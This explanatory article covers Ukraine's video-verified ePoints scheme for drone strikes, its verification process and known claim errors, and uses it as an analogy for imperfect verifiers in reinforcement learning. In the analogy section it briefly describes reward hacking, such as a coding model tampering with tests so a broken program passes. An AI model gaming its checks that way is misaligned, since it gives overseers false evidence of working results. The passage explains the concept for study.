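# Ukraine's video-verified drone points scheme and what its failures show about imperfect verifiers in reinforcement learning

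## What the points scheme is, and why it resembles reward-based training

The Army of Drones Bonus is a Ukrainian government scheme that awards military units points for battlefield results, mostly drone strikes on Russian soldiers and equipment, once officials have confirmed those results on video. Units spend these "ePoints" on drones, electronic jammers and ground robots at Brave1 Market, a state online store. Brave1, the government's defence-technology agency, came up with the competition. Its head, Andrii Hrytseniuk, described the incentive as "The more you destroy, the more you receive" in The Washington Post's May 2026 article *Ukraine turns war into a video game*.

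Developers of AI models use a similar arrangement in reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task, a checker decides whether the attempt succeeded, and training makes the kinds of attempt that pass more likely. In both settings, the reward depends on the checker's verdict, which can be wrong.

### History and organisers

The scheme began with a soft launch in August 2024, as reported in the New York Times article *Ukraine has gamified its war effort* (Barker, 2025). That date is consistent with *Drones, EW, and NRK for hit targets*, a mid-2025 report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, which cites the Ministry of Digital Transformation as saying that the programme had been running for more than ten months.

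For most of the scheme's first year, units had no store where they could spend their points. The State Service of Special Communications, which handles government communications, did nearly all the work. According to Mezha's *"E-points" for destroyed Russian equipment will now be overseen*, its staff checked claims, took units' requests for equipment, signed contracts with suppliers and delivered the goods to the front. A platoon commander quoted in Kabachynskyi's *How Ukraine Turned a Point-Based Rewards System Into an Effective Model* said deliveries in this period took two weeks to a month.

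Brave1 Market opened in April 2025. Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation, compared it to Amazon. The Kyiv Independent reported that units at first bought from its catalogue at their own expense. They could pay in points from August 2025, when the government connected the store to DELTA, the military's battlefield information system, and to a separate system for orders and deliveries. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine dates the first order under the new model to 4 August.

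This staggered start explains why some sources put the launch in 2025. Khomenko's *Ukraine Launches Point-Based Rewards for Drone Operators* presented the scheme as new that spring, though only the store was new. The phrase "launched in August 2025" on Digital State UA's official page, *Ukraine’s Brave1 Market*, refers to the new model but is easy to misread. Totals counted from August 2025 leave out the scheme's first year.

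Responsibilities also changed in 2025, when Brave1 took over checking claims and awarding points, and the Defence Procurement Agency, part of the Ministry of Defence, took on purchasing and supply. The Ministry of Digital Transformation kept control of policy. Fedorov, who helped devise the scheme, had become defence minister by January 2026, so he heads the ministry that now publishes most of the figures. Brave1 both checks the claims and runs the store. Outsiders therefore have little to test the figures against, since the public leaderboard names the ten best drone teams each month but, as Barker notes, leaves out their point totals. None of this is evidence that the figures are wrong.

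By mid-2025 more than 400 units had joined the scheme, about 95% of all those operating drones along the front, according to digital ministry figures that UNN reported. Soldiers told Barker that some infantry units without a proper drone team had created one to earn equipment. ArmyInform's *Nearly 820,000 Targets Hit and 240,000 Russians Eliminated* lists the ten highest scorers of 2025, including the drone brigade Birds of Magyar in first place, a special unit of the Security Service of Ukraine in second, and the drone regiment Achilles in sixth.

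The scheme now covers more than the drones in its name. Censor.NET's *Army of Drones.Bonus program expands* reported that artillery and mine-laying already earned points when the government added supply runs by ground robots. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market* also lists reconnaissance and evacuation missions. By spring 2026 the scheme also covered air force operations, snipers, and the mobile crews that shoot down Shahed attack drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026).

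### How points become equipment

The unit's side of the process runs through three connected computer systems, which the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, in *How the military can obtain equipment through DOT-Chain Defence*, describes step by step:

1. An authorised member of the unit logs in to DELTA, which also opens the Brave1 Market catalogue.
2. The unit uploads video and photographs of its strikes to DELTA. Reviewers check them and credit points for each target they confirm.
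3. The balance appears in Brave1 Market, where the unit picks what it wants and confirms the order.
4. The order passes to DOT-Chain Defence, the procurement agency's system for orders and deliveries. The manufacturer arranges the drop-off point directly with the unit.
5. The unit and the supplier sign a digital delivery note. The supplier, the unit's commander and the procurement agency then sign an acceptance certificate, and the state pays.

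The ministry put the average time from order to delivery at ten days. The 3rd Separate Assault Brigade, the first unit to receive drones this way, waited six days, according to Digital State UA.

The ministry describes the drones that units order with points as additional to central supply, so a unit with no points still receives equipment through ordinary channels. Points determine which units get extra drones, and which models. Mezha reported that points can also count toward state awards and leave. Officials also value the orders as a record of what soldiers at the front choose when they have a choice, and the ministry uses this record, together with strike data, when deciding what to buy centrally.

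### What a strike earned in 2025

The fullest public record of the points table comes from Barker in October 2025:

| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Soldier wounded | 8 |
| Soldier killed | 12 |
| Drone pilot wounded | 15 |
| Drone pilot killed | 25 |
| Soldier captured with the help of a drone | 120 |
| Tank damaged | 20 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 |
| Multiple-launch rocket system destroyed | up to 70 |

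One of these ratios has official support. Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program* states that a capture earns ten times as many points as a kill, which matches the table's 120 and 12. The table shows the values at one point in time, since the government adjusts them as Russian tactics change. Outsiders cannot update it because the values had been classified by May 2026, according to The Washington Post.

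Prices come from a video that Robert Brovdi, commander of Ukraine's unmanned systems forces, posted in June 2025. A basic attack drone cost 1.3 points and one with a thermal camera 4.5. A Vampire, a heavy bomber drone that carries up to 33 pounds of explosives, cost 43. If these prices still held in October, killing one soldier at that month's point values would have paid for nine basic drones. The commander of the Achilles regiment told Barker that Ukraine needs at least two attack drones for every Russian infantryman, so a unit that used two for a confirmed kill could have replaced both and bought seven more. Four kills would have paid for a Vampire, and capturing one soldier would have earned almost enough for three.

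Brovdi said that his former brigade, the Birds of Magyar, hit about 6,500 targets in May 2025, including 2,221 soldiers. It earned more than 25,000 points and traded them for 600 Vampire drones. That is about four points a target, far fewer than a tank or a pilot earns, so even the leaderboard's top unit must have hit mostly low-scoring targets.

### How large the scheme is, and what a "hit" counts

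Fedorov reported nearly 820,000 targets hit under the scheme in 2025, including more than 240,000 Russian personnel. On 19 November 2026 the Ministry of Defence announced that drones had hit more than 2 million targets since January. Monthly hits rose from about 105,800 in January to 257,264 in October, according to Averre (2026) in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*. The ministry also reported that units had received more than 774,000 pieces of equipment through the marketplace by November.

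Averre explains that a "hit" means only that the drone struck what its pilot aimed at. A tank that drives away with a damaged track is a hit, and so is a tank that burns out, but the first earns 20 points and the second earns 40. The number of hits may also differ from the number of separate objects struck. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* gives 820,000 as the number of reports on engagement results over a year, and two drones that strike the same truck an hour apart can produce two reports.

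The personnel figures need similar care because official statements variously describe soldiers as "eliminated", "killed or wounded" and "killed or seriously wounded". Emil Kastehelmi, of the Finnish analysis group Black Bird, told The Washington Post that Ukraine's casualty reports do not separate the dead from the wounded, and that it is unclear whether some of the wounded later return to combat.

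The trend in the ministry's monthly figures depends on which targets are counted. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026) reports that verified strikes almost doubled between January and June, from about 105,800 to about 200,200. The ministry's *Ukraine’s drones have inflicted over 300,000 russian casualties* (2026) reports that casualties from drones fell from 29,572 to 27,072 over the same months. People made up 28% of the hits in January and under 14% in June, so the growth came entirely from other targets, such as vehicles, drones, positions and equipment. Possible reasons include more drones in the air, fewer exposed soldiers, better reporting, and a longer list of things that earn points, but the published totals cannot separate them. The rise in hits also does not show that damage to the Russian army doubled.

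The ministry says that every hit is on video in DELTA and that Brave1 has verified it. Outsiders have seen only samples of that footage, and The Washington Post could not independently confirm the strike videos in its report.

### The parallel with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system through reward. The system tries something, the attempt is given a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For example, a language model learning to solve maths problems might write eight solutions to the same problem. A small program compares each final answer with the known one and gives 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. The algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of working that earned a 1. This process is repeated with other problems many thousands of times.

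The **policy** is the rule by which the model chooses its outputs, and training adjusts it. For a drone unit, the policy is its working habits, such as which stretch of road to watch, which target to attack first, and whether to keep a second drone in the air to film the result. Points can change these habits if commanders start trying to earn more of them. How far commanders do this is open to dispute. A drone commander in the Achilles regiment, call sign Stun, told Barker that his team goes where it is needed, "not chasing after points", though he admitted to arguments with other units over who had earned them.

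The scheme also changes how units fight in a second way, which doesn't depend on the pilots' motives. A unit whose habits earn many points receives more drones and flies more missions, so its way of fighting makes up a larger share of all the fighting. A unit with equally good habits that earn fewer points receives fewer drones. The mix of behaviour along the front therefore shifts toward whatever the scheme rewards, even if no pilot ever looks at the points table. This is by design. Kabachynskyi describes the purpose as strengthening the most effective teams, whereas the older practice was to spread drones evenly.

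An **outcome reward** is a reward for a result, whatever steps led to it. The maths program checks only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer through a lucky mistake scores as well as a sound one. Most ePoints are also outcome rewards, since a unit earns 40 points for destroying a tank whether it planned the strike for a week or found the tank by chance. Reconnaissance points are a partial exception, because spotting a target is a step toward a strike.

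The **verifier** is the person, rule or model that decides whether a claimed result counts. In the maths example it is the program that compares answers, and in the Ukrainian scheme it is the Brave1 staff who review the uploaded footage. The staff were not at the scene. They judge a recording that the claimant made and chose to submit.

Verifiers make two kinds of error. A **false acceptance** occurs when the verifier approves an untrue claim, as when reviewers credit a unit with destroying a vehicle that was already a wreck. A **false rejection** occurs when it rejects a true claim, as when a soldier was killed but the camera cut out too soon to show it. The false acceptance rate is the share of *untrue* claims that the verifier approves, and the false rejection rate is the share of *true* claims that it rejects.

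The false acceptance rate, which is the share of untrue claims that the verifier approves, can differ greatly from the share of approved claims that are untrue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that units submit 900 true claims and 100 untrue ones, and that the verifier wrongly rejects 10% of the true claims and wrongly approves 10% of the untrue ones. It approves 810 true claims and 10 untrue ones, so about 1% of the approved total is false. If half of the 1,000 claims were untrue and the error rates stayed the same, it would approve 450 true claims and 50 untrue ones, and 10% of the approved total would be false. The reliability of a figure for "verified hits" therefore depends on the claimants' honesty and care as well as the reviewers' accuracy. Ukraine's government has published the number of approved hits, but neither error rate can be calculated from that number alone.

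**Reward hacking** means earning a reward without achieving what the reward was meant to encourage. A coding model rewarded when its program passes a set of tests may learn to tamper with the tests and leave the program broken. A drone unit would be doing the same if it filmed an old wreck from a new angle and claimed it as a new kill. It would also be reward hacking if it used its drones on abandoned vehicles because they still earned points, even though its claims could be entirely true.

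The scheme's reward can fail to match its purpose in four ways. Reviewers can accept a false claim. They can award points twice for one result, when two units claim it or the same unit claims it twice. A real strike can earn no points because no camera recorded the proof. And reviewers can judge every video correctly while the points table assigns many points to something that does little to help win the war.

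## How a strike claim is filmed, submitted and checked

How often these errors happen depends on what evidence the reviewers in Kyiv receive and how they check it. In April 2026 the Spartan Brigade, an assault unit in Ukraine's National Guard, claimed points for killing a Russian soldier in a field in eastern Ukraine and submitted two videos. In the attack drone's video, the soldier notices the drone when it is nearly on him, throws up his hands and starts to run, and then the picture cuts out. The other, from a surveillance drone, shows his body lying still and zooms in on his face. The Washington Post, which described both videos, could not independently verify them.

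### From the strike to the award

Each submission needs at least two supporting videos, according to The Washington Post. *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* (Shevko, 2025) reported the same requirement a year earlier, citing Denys N., a pilot in the 152nd Separate Jaeger Brigade. His crew needed footage from the attack drone as it approached the target, and zoomed-in footage taken at the same time by a Mavic (a small commercial camera drone) or something similar, confirming the destruction. The official guide from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence asks for video and photographic evidence but gives no minimum number, so the two-video rule is known from the newspaper and the pilot, not from a published regulation.

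The rule exists because the most common attack drones destroy their own cameras. The pilot of an FPV ("first-person view") drone steers through its camera and flies it into the target, where it explodes. The video therefore shows what the pilot aimed at and how close the drone came, but not what the explosion did. An observer drone has to film the result, and if its camera was pointed elsewhere, a real strike may earn nothing. Vampires and other bombers drop their load and fly on, so they can sometimes film the result themselves.

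Pilots send their footage to their commanders immediately, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), and the unit uploads its claims to DELTA. Each strike in DELTA carries coordinates, a time and the crew's number, according to Brovdi, the unmanned systems commander. He said in a May 2026 interview, reported in dev.ua's *There are units in which out of 100 targets submitted*, that even the biggest sceptics could not argue with these details. In early 2026 DELTA gained a module called Mission Control, which replaced two paper forms. Crews now enter their mission results directly into the system, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine.

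These details are better evidence if the drone's electronics log them automatically, because a soldier typing them in could make a mistake or lie. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026) describes duty officers in a command post entering a target's coordinates by hand, so at least some of the data is typed. Brovdi did not say which of the three details DELTA fills in automatically.

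The footage then goes to a central office in Kyiv, where, Fedorov told Barker, experts award points based on time stamps and verified destruction. BBC journalists visited the analysts for *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* and found them going through the footage, verifying each hit and awarding points to the unit responsible. One analyst, whom the BBC calls Volodia, said they sort results into "hit" and "destroyed", which earn different numbers of points.

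For a tank, the choice between those categories is worth 20 points, enough to buy fifteen basic attack drones at June 2025 prices. The boundary between them is unclear. The BBC and Barker report that the lower award is for a "damaged" tank, but Petrov reports in *Brave1 details evolving "ePoints" systems for decentralised procurement* that Brave1's director gave "immobilising" as the condition. A tank that drives away with a wrecked gun sight is damaged but not immobilised. A tank that has stopped and is smoking might burn out within the hour, or its crew might tow it home and repair it. The analyst has to assign each case to one of the two categories or reject the claim, using footage that ends when the observer drone leaves.

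Official documents describe the start and end of this process much better than the middle. The ministry's guide explains how to upload evidence and spend points. It makes the Ministry of Digital Transformation and Brave1 responsible for everything in between, but says only that the points follow "verification". Outsiders know about the filming mostly from pilots, and about the review mostly from reporters whom officials allowed to visit. The BBC agreed not to reveal the office's location or the analysts' real names. Neither the BBC nor Barker gives the written criteria for "destroyed", if any exist, or reports whether a second analyst repeats the first one's work.

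### Checks by auditors and neighbouring units

Brovdi said his command had also formed an "audit body" whose members sit at command posts, closer to the fighting, and check claims before units submit them. If the evidence is too weak, they can require the pilot to fly another reconnaissance mission and bring back proof of the destruction.

The wreck may be gone by the time analysts in Kyiv review a claim, but an auditor at the command post can ask for a second flight while it is still there. This should reduce both kinds of verifier error, since a second flight can confirm a true claim that would have been rejected or expose a false one that would have been accepted.

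Auditing also changes the mix of claims that reaches Kyiv. In the earlier invented example of 900 true claims and 100 untrue ones, 10 untrue claims got through. If auditors had first stopped half of the untrue claims, only 5 would have got through. This assumes that Kyiv would catch the same share of the remaining untrue claims, which is optimistic because a claim that has fooled an auditor is probably convincing.

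However, the auditors belong to the same branch as the units whose claims they check, and those units gain drones from approved claims. But their commander also has reasons to want strict auditing, since a reputation for inflated claims would hurt his best units. Brovdi was speaking for the unmanned systems forces, and dev.ua's account mentions no equivalent body for the many drone teams in other branches.

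Neighbouring units provide the other check, which followed a dispute over a brigade whose December 2024 results contained errors. Yurii Butusov, a Ukrainian journalist who investigated the dispute, explains in *Destruction rating* that the verification team tightened its procedures and let adjacent formations cross-check each unit's strike reports.

Neighbouring units often have their own drones over the same fields, and they know things an analyst in Kyiv can't see in a clip, such as whether an armoured vehicle was there that morning. They also have a reason to look closely, because they can lose rank and equipment when a rival inflates its score. The same motive makes them poor judges, so their objections are more useful for prompting a second review than for deciding the claim. The archive makes that review possible, since every strike counted in 2025 was recorded, according to the office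 of the President of Ukraine (2026).

Butusov himself pointed out the drawback that units start to compete for targets when they can see one another's results. He proposed splitting the ranking into two lists, one for drone units that support troops in their own sector and another for those that operate across many sectors.

### What "confirmed" has to mean

"This strike is confirmed" sounds like a single judgement, but it combines at least six propositions, and different evidence bears on each.

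| Proposition | Attack drone's video | Time and place | Second camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| The footage is genuine | Little proof alone, since people can edit or generate a clip | Can expose a clip whose light or terrain does not fit | Two views of one event are harder to fake than one |
| It is recent | Season and weather give a rough date | Strongest evidence, if a machine set the clock | Should show the same moment |
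| This unit made the strike | Shows one drone's approach, not the others nearby | Places a crew in the area at that minute | May show which weapon landed |
| The target is what it seems | A close view just before impact | Can link to earlier sightings | May show movement before the strike or debris after it |
| The damage is as claimed | Almost nothing after contact | Tells a later flight where to look | Strongest evidence |
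| The scheme has not already paid for it | May show old damage | Strongest evidence, if reviewers search earlier claims | May show old damage or distinguishing marks |

A claim is valid only if all six propositions are true. If a reviewer is 98% sure of each one, and the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all six are true is about 89%. Reviewers who check damage carefully can still approve many bad claims if they assume the other five propositions are true.

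Brovdi said that units cannot submit fabricated or old footage because the verification system is so selective. No outsider has published a test of that claim, and there is little evidence against it. A video that circulated online alleged that Ukrainian soldiers got stock and AI-generated clips from a site called StrikeVidMarket to claim false kills. Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated fake investigation* found that the video named no authors and offered no evidence, and that a detection service rated its narrator's voice 99.3% likely to be AI-generated. Ukrinform is Ukraine's state news agency and so is not neutral, but any viewer can check whether the video offers evidence.

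Fake battlefield footage has nonetheless become easier to make. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) describes Russian sources using AI-generated and AI-altered videos to claim ground that Russian forces had not taken. Much of this appeared to be a grassroots effort by military bloggers, so making such videos does not require state resources. Realistic footage is therefore weaker evidence than it was when the scheme began, and a reviewer needs to know how it reached the system.

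A unit can edit a clip before uploading it, but it has almost no time to alter live video, which arrives while the strike is happening. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *The battlefield video analysis platform known as Vezha is now accessible*, describes software that streams drone footage into DELTA in real time. Averre reports that DELTA draws on live feeds before Brave1's specialists see the strike footage, but does not say whether the specialists compare an uploaded clip with the original stream.

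Reviewers have to credit the right unit, and several crews often attack one target. In the command post that Méheut and Konovalova visited, three drones went after one Russian soldier. The first missed, and the duty officer passed the location and the video to teams from two other units. If one of those teams had then hit him, more than one unit could have held genuine, recent footage of a drone diving at the same man. Crew numbers and times would show who was there and in what order, but reviewers would probably need the observer's view to tell whose drone hit him.

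Both armies put out decoys, which are wooden or inflatable copies of guns and vehicles, to draw fire. A pilot who hits one may submit a claim in good faith, with genuine footage of a large explosion and an accurate time, and be wrong only about what the target was. The reviewer's best evidence comes from before the strike, when a real gun would have fired and left tracks as it moved, and from after it, when a wooden copy would have left splinters.

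Adding a second camera does little to expose a good decoy, because the decoy looks real from both angles. Suppose each video alone would mislead a reviewer one time in ten. If the errors were unrelated, both videos would mislead the reviewer only one time in a hundred, but with a good decoy the rate stays close to one in ten. The second camera helps much more in assessing damage, because it films what the first could not.

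Reviewers face the same difficulty with people, even when nobody is trying to deceive them. The Washington Post wrote that the soldier in the Spartan Brigade's claim "appeared to be an infantryman", worth 12 points. A drone pilot is worth about twice as much but may look the same running across a field. To tell them apart, reviewers would need other evidence, such as an antenna or a control set nearby, or earlier footage of the man launching a drone.

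Volodia told the BBC that artillery was the hardest part of his job, because "the Russians are very good at hiding and digging". He showed the reporters a video of a drone weaving through trees and into a trench that concealed a gun. In a case like this, the attack drone may have the only clear view of the target, and it loses that view on impact. An observer overhead would see branches and smoke. A fire or a second explosion would suggest that ammunition had gone off, but a gun can also be destroyed without either, or survive under a collapsed roof.

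Narrowing the claim can make such cases easier to judge. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counts shelters as targets alongside people, vehicles and weapons. Reviewers can confirm from aerial footage that a drone hit a shelter, even if they can't tell who was inside. Brovdi gave the example of a destroyed building with soldiers in it, whose deaths no camera could show. The narrower claim is more reliable, but it may leave out the most important result.

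**No earlier payment.** A video can't prove that no earlier claim exists, so the reviewer has to search the records, and DELTA could help. An officer clicked on its map marker for a Russian howitzer and showed Méheut and Konovalova when units had first spotted the gun, how often they had attacked it and which units had done so. The feature exists to keep crews from wasting drones on a gun that is already disabled. It would be equally useful to reviewers in Kyiv, although the article does not say that they use it. It should work best for targets that stay in place. A truck that drives away after a first hit may get a new marker in the next village, without the record of that hit.

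### The reviewing load

All of this takes time, and the number of claims has grown quickly. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025) quotes the then defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, as saying that DELTA had verified more than 130,000 damaged and destroyed targets in two months, or about 2,100 a day. In October 2026 the ministry counted 257,264 hits, or about 8,300 a day, nearly four times the earlier rate.

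If each claim took three minutes to check, October's hits would have needed about 415 hours of reviewing a day, or 52 eight-hour shifts. Filling those shifts would take about 73 analysts, each working five days a week. Three minutes is a tight assumption, since it leaves a minute and a half for each of two videos and no time to search earlier claims. The work would take 17 shifts a day at one minute a claim and 173 at ten minutes.

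The real workload must be higher, because the 257,264 claims are only those that passed. If reviewers rejected one claim in ten, they had to check about 9,200 a day, which would take 58 shifts at three minutes per claim. The time per claim probably varies widely, from seconds for a clip of a quadcopter breaking up in the air to perhaps a quarter of an hour for one of a gun in a trench.

A government at war could manage any of these numbers, but it is less clear whether staffing kept up. Monthly hits were almost two and a half times as high in October as in January, so a team that had three minutes for each claim in January would have had about 74 seconds in October if it hired nobody. Rushed reviewers might approve doubtful claims or reject them, and the published totals would not show which. Neither the BBC nor Barker gives the size of the team, so outsiders cannot work out how long an analyst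 spends on each claim.

### Whether software judges claims

Software could help handle such a load, and DELTA already contains a good deal of it, but its main AI tool for video, Avengers, looks for targets. Avengers analyses more than 100,000 battlefield streams a month, according to Averre. On the screens that Méheut and Konovalova saw, it drew green frames around Russian equipment, blue ones around Ukrainian forces and orange ones where it could not easily distinguish the two. A red frame marked a Russian soldier running along a tree line, and officers then decided what to do about him.

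A detector can provide evidence that the target in a video is a tank, though a good decoy may fool it. Detection alone does not establish who hit the tank, whether it can still move or whether another unit has already claimed it.

Avengers also appears to analyse only a small part of the footage. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said DELTA carried more than 75,000 video streams a day in mid-2026, or over 2 million a month. If the ministry and Averre count streams the same way, Avengers analyses about one in twenty.

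The published accuracy figure is also for detection. Shmyhal said in October 2025 that DELTA's AI detected "unique equipment units" with 70% accuracy, in an average of 2.2 seconds, according to Euromaidan Press. He did not say how many of the errors were missed vehicles and how many were false alarms. That accuracy can be useful for finding targets, because an officer looks at the screen before anyone launches a drone. A program that judged claims with the same accuracy would get about 2,500 of every 8,300 wrong.

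Clarity, another Ukrainian program, finds Russian equipment and activity in photos and videos. Fedorov said that it cut analysts' workload by nearly 90%, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian "Clarity" AI tool detects Russian military equipment in photos and videos* (2025). A similar caution applies to this figure, because Clarity saves analysts from searching hours of reconnaissance footage for something worth attacking. A strike claim arrives as a short clip in which the unit has already found the target, so there is much less footage to search.

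The accounts of the review describe people doing the checking. The BBC met analysts, Fedorov spoke of experts, and in November 2026 Averre still attributed the work to specialists at Brave1. Software may already help them in ways that nobody has made public, for instance by sorting claims or flagging two that share a time and place. Ukraine could also train a program to give verdicts, using its large archive of strike videos that analysts have already judged. The program would learn from the analysts' wrong decisions as well as their right ones, so if they had regularly mistaken a certain kind of decoy for a real gun, it would probably do the same.

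## False claims, and how many get through

A unit can submit a false claim without anyone meaning to deceive. A pilot makes an honest error if he sees a soldier fall and lie still and reports a kill, but the soldier gets up and walks away once the observer drone has left. Careless checking happens later in the process, for instance when the unit's duty officer enters a claim without watching the whole video and a reviewer in Kyiv approves it just as quickly. Deliberate inflation means someone knows what happened and claims more, perhaps by reporting a damaged truck as destroyed. In a fabrication, there was no such strike, and the unit submits old footage under a new date or a computer-generated clip.

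Only inflation and fabrication are dishonest, so "gaming" doesn't describe every false claim, and mistakes need a different remedy. The threat of punishment may stop a commander who is thinking about lying, but correcting a pilot who believes his own mistaken report requires footage from a second camera. Once reviewers approve a false claim, the unit gets its points and the false result goes into the national total, whether or not anybody lied.

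### How far honest error can go

Fighter pilots in the Second World War overclaimed heavily, and historians mostly attribute this to confusion rather than lying. On 15 September 1940, at the height of the Battle of Britain, the British Air Ministry announced that its forces had shot down 185 German aircraft. The Germans lost about 60 that day, according to German records that British officials studied after the war, so about two-thirds of the claims were wrong. Between July and October, British forces claimed about 2,700 aircraft and the Germans lost about 1,730, so at least 36% of those claims were wrong.

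These claims had already passed a check. An intelligence officer questioned each pilot after landing and sorted his claims into "destroyed", "probable" and "damaged". But the officer often had little more than the pilot's word, and the pilot had seen the fight for only a few seconds. A pilot who followed a falling aircraft to watch it crash was an easy target. A German fighter diving away at full throttle could trail dark smoke and appear to be on fire. Several pilots might also fire at the same bomber and each claim it. Errors tended to grow with the number of aircraft in a fight, which helps explain why 15 September was so much worse than the average.

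Drone crews have better evidence than the British pilots of 1940 had, because an observer drone can stay over the target after a strike while its pilot remains on the ground. The British figures therefore can't be used to estimate how many ePoints claims are false. But drone crews can be misled in some of the same ways, because an FPV drone's video ends at about the moment of impact and several crews may attack the same soldier. British officials learned the size of their error only from German loss records, and Ukraine would need the Russian army's records to learn the size of its own.

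### The brigade that topped the ranking in December 2024

The best-documented failure of the Ukrainian checks dates from the scheme's first winter. In December 2024 one brigade reported more destroyed targets than the Birds of Magyar, the National Guard's Lazar detachment and the Security Service's Alpha centre, which were among the country's best drone units. The Ministry of Digital Transformation had put all the units in one ranking, so they could all see the result. Other units flying over the same area knew roughly what was happening there and did not believe the brigade's figures. Butusov wrote in *Destruction rating* that they complained partly out of pride, but the ranking also affected who received additional drones.

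Butusov investigated and found three kinds of error in the brigade's record:

- The database listed the death of a single soldier several times.
- It listed two assault groups, each of four soldiers, as killed, although the video showed that this had not happened.
- It listed an armoured vehicle as destroyed when nothing had hit or damaged it.

He found one cause inside the brigade, which did not check its claims the way other units in the area did. In Kyiv that month, the President's Office took over drone distribution from Fedorov, and it was unclear whom the verification team answered to. Butusov writes that control weakened as a result and the discrepancies went unnoticed.

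The error about the assault groups is the most revealing, because the video itself contained the evidence needed to reject the claim. Someone had to compare the footage with the claim, and neither a second camera nor forgery-detection software would have helped. At the point values of October 2025, eight soldiers killed would have earned 96 points, enough for 73 basic attack drones at June 2025 prices, though the point values in December 2024 may have been different.

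Careless checking fits this pattern better than fabrication, since a forger would be unlikely to attach a video that contradicts his own claim. Deliberate inflation is harder to rule out, because a unit that had noticed nobody was watching the videos could attach almost anything. Butusov describes errors and does not accuse the brigade of fraud, and he writes that it had fought with outstanding effectiveness and inflicted heavy losses.

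After a reassessment, the brigade lost 300 points and its ranking changed slightly. Butusov gives neither the brigade's total nor the number of claims reassessed, so we can't calculate an error rate from the 300 points. They would be about 1% of a monthly total like that of the Birds of Magyar in May 2025, but 10% of a total of 3,000.

The repairs included tightening procedures, cross-checking between neighbouring units and restoring the verification team's management. Butusov also asked commanders to check their January reports carefully before their colleagues and the verification team saw them, and warned that a public scandal could damage careers.

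He concluded that the verification system had proved good at finding errors quickly and correcting them. By his own account, the correction seems to have been quick, but neighbours raised the alarm after the team in Kyiv had let the errors through. The neighbours had an unusually strong reason to look, because the brigade had beaten the most famous units in the country. They would have less reason to check a brigade whose inflated claims moved it from fortieth place to thirtieth.

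Butusov is also not a neutral source, since he says he once proposed such a ranking. However, he published details that made it look bad. He does not name the brigade or the people who reassessed its claims, so his findings are hard for outsiders to check.

### What a 40% rejection rate means

Brovdi, the unmanned systems commander, has given the only public figure for how many claims fail. In some units, which he would not name, 40 of every 100 claims were rejected in April 2026, dev.ua reported. The article's English version reads "40% of goals are eliminated", which sounds as if these units destroyed 40% of their targets, but the Ukrainian verb, *vidsiiuietsia*, means "screened out".

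The article's headline and opening accuse units of submitting false data and inflating their results, but Brovdi's quoted words do not include that accusation. He offered the 40% as evidence of how carefully the reviewers select. Dishonest units would produce a high rejection rate, but so would strict reviewers or crews that often fly without an observer.

Brovdi made the remark in an interview with the online newspaper Ukrainska Pravda. *Ukraine's drone commander proposes universal Standard 10 formula for UAV crews* (Buderatskyi, 2026) reported another part of the interview on 14 May, and it gives a reason to watch the rate closely. Brovdi wants every attack drone crew in the defence forces to aim to kill ten Russian soldiers a month. He put the current average at about three, compared with 15.2 for crews in his own branch and 30.6 for the Birds of Magyar. He thinks crews can reach ten without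 extra resources, by making one successful strike every two or three days. They may be able to, but a crew averaging three could also get closer to ten by claiming doubtful cases that it used to leave out, and a commander with a monthly target has less reason to stop it.

The rejected claims may include many real strikes. A crew may have hit its target but lacked the second video or chosen the wrong category, or another unit may already have received the points. Some claims may still have been waiting for a decision, depending on how Brovdi's staff counted. In May, Brovdi said the verified total in DELTA ran 9–12% behind the actual figure while checking continued, according to Censor.NET's *Over 6,000 ruscists killed and wounded since early May* (2026). He also put unconfirmed results at 18–20% on average. If that average and the 40% measure the same thing, which is not certain, the worst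 units have claims go unconfirmed about twice as often as average. That would be a good reason to inspect them, but it would not show that they lie.

The rejection rate is the share of all claims that reviewers turn down, whereas a fraud rate would be the share that the unit knew to be untrue. We also can't work out the false acceptance rate from the rejection rate, because it depends on the false claims that reviewers accepted.

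An example with invented error rates shows how little the rejection rate reveals by itself. Suppose a unit submits 800 claims and reviewers reject 40%, leaving 480 approved. Suppose also that reviewers approve 90% of true claims. The number of untrue claims among the 480 then depends on the false acceptance rate:

| | False acceptance rate 10% | False acceptance rate 30% | False acceptance rate 50% |
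|---|---|---|---|
| True claims submitted | 500 | 400 | 200 |
| Untrue claims submitted | 300 | 400 | 600 |
| True claims approved | 450 | 360 | 180 |
| Untrue claims approved | 30 | 120 | 300 |
| Total approved | 480 | 480 | 480 |
| Share of approved claims that are untrue | about 6% | 25% | about 63% |

The top two rows differ between columns because the total must be 480 in each. If reviewers approve a larger share of untrue claims and still reject 40% of all claims, the unit must have submitted more untrue claims. Raising the false acceptance rate from 10% to 30% therefore quadruples the number of untrue claims approved, from 30 to 120, because there are more of them and a larger share get through.

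The same calculation works for any unit. Let *A* be the share of all claims that reviewers approve, *a* the share of true claims they approve, and *f* the false acceptance rate. Then:

share of approved claims that are untrue = *f* × (*a* − *A*) ÷ (*A* × (*a* − *f*))

With *A* at 0.6, *a* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.1, this gives 0.03 ÷ 0.48, or about 6%. The answer depends less on how often reviewers approve true claims. If they approve 80% of them instead of 90%, the shares for the first two columns become about 5% and 20%.

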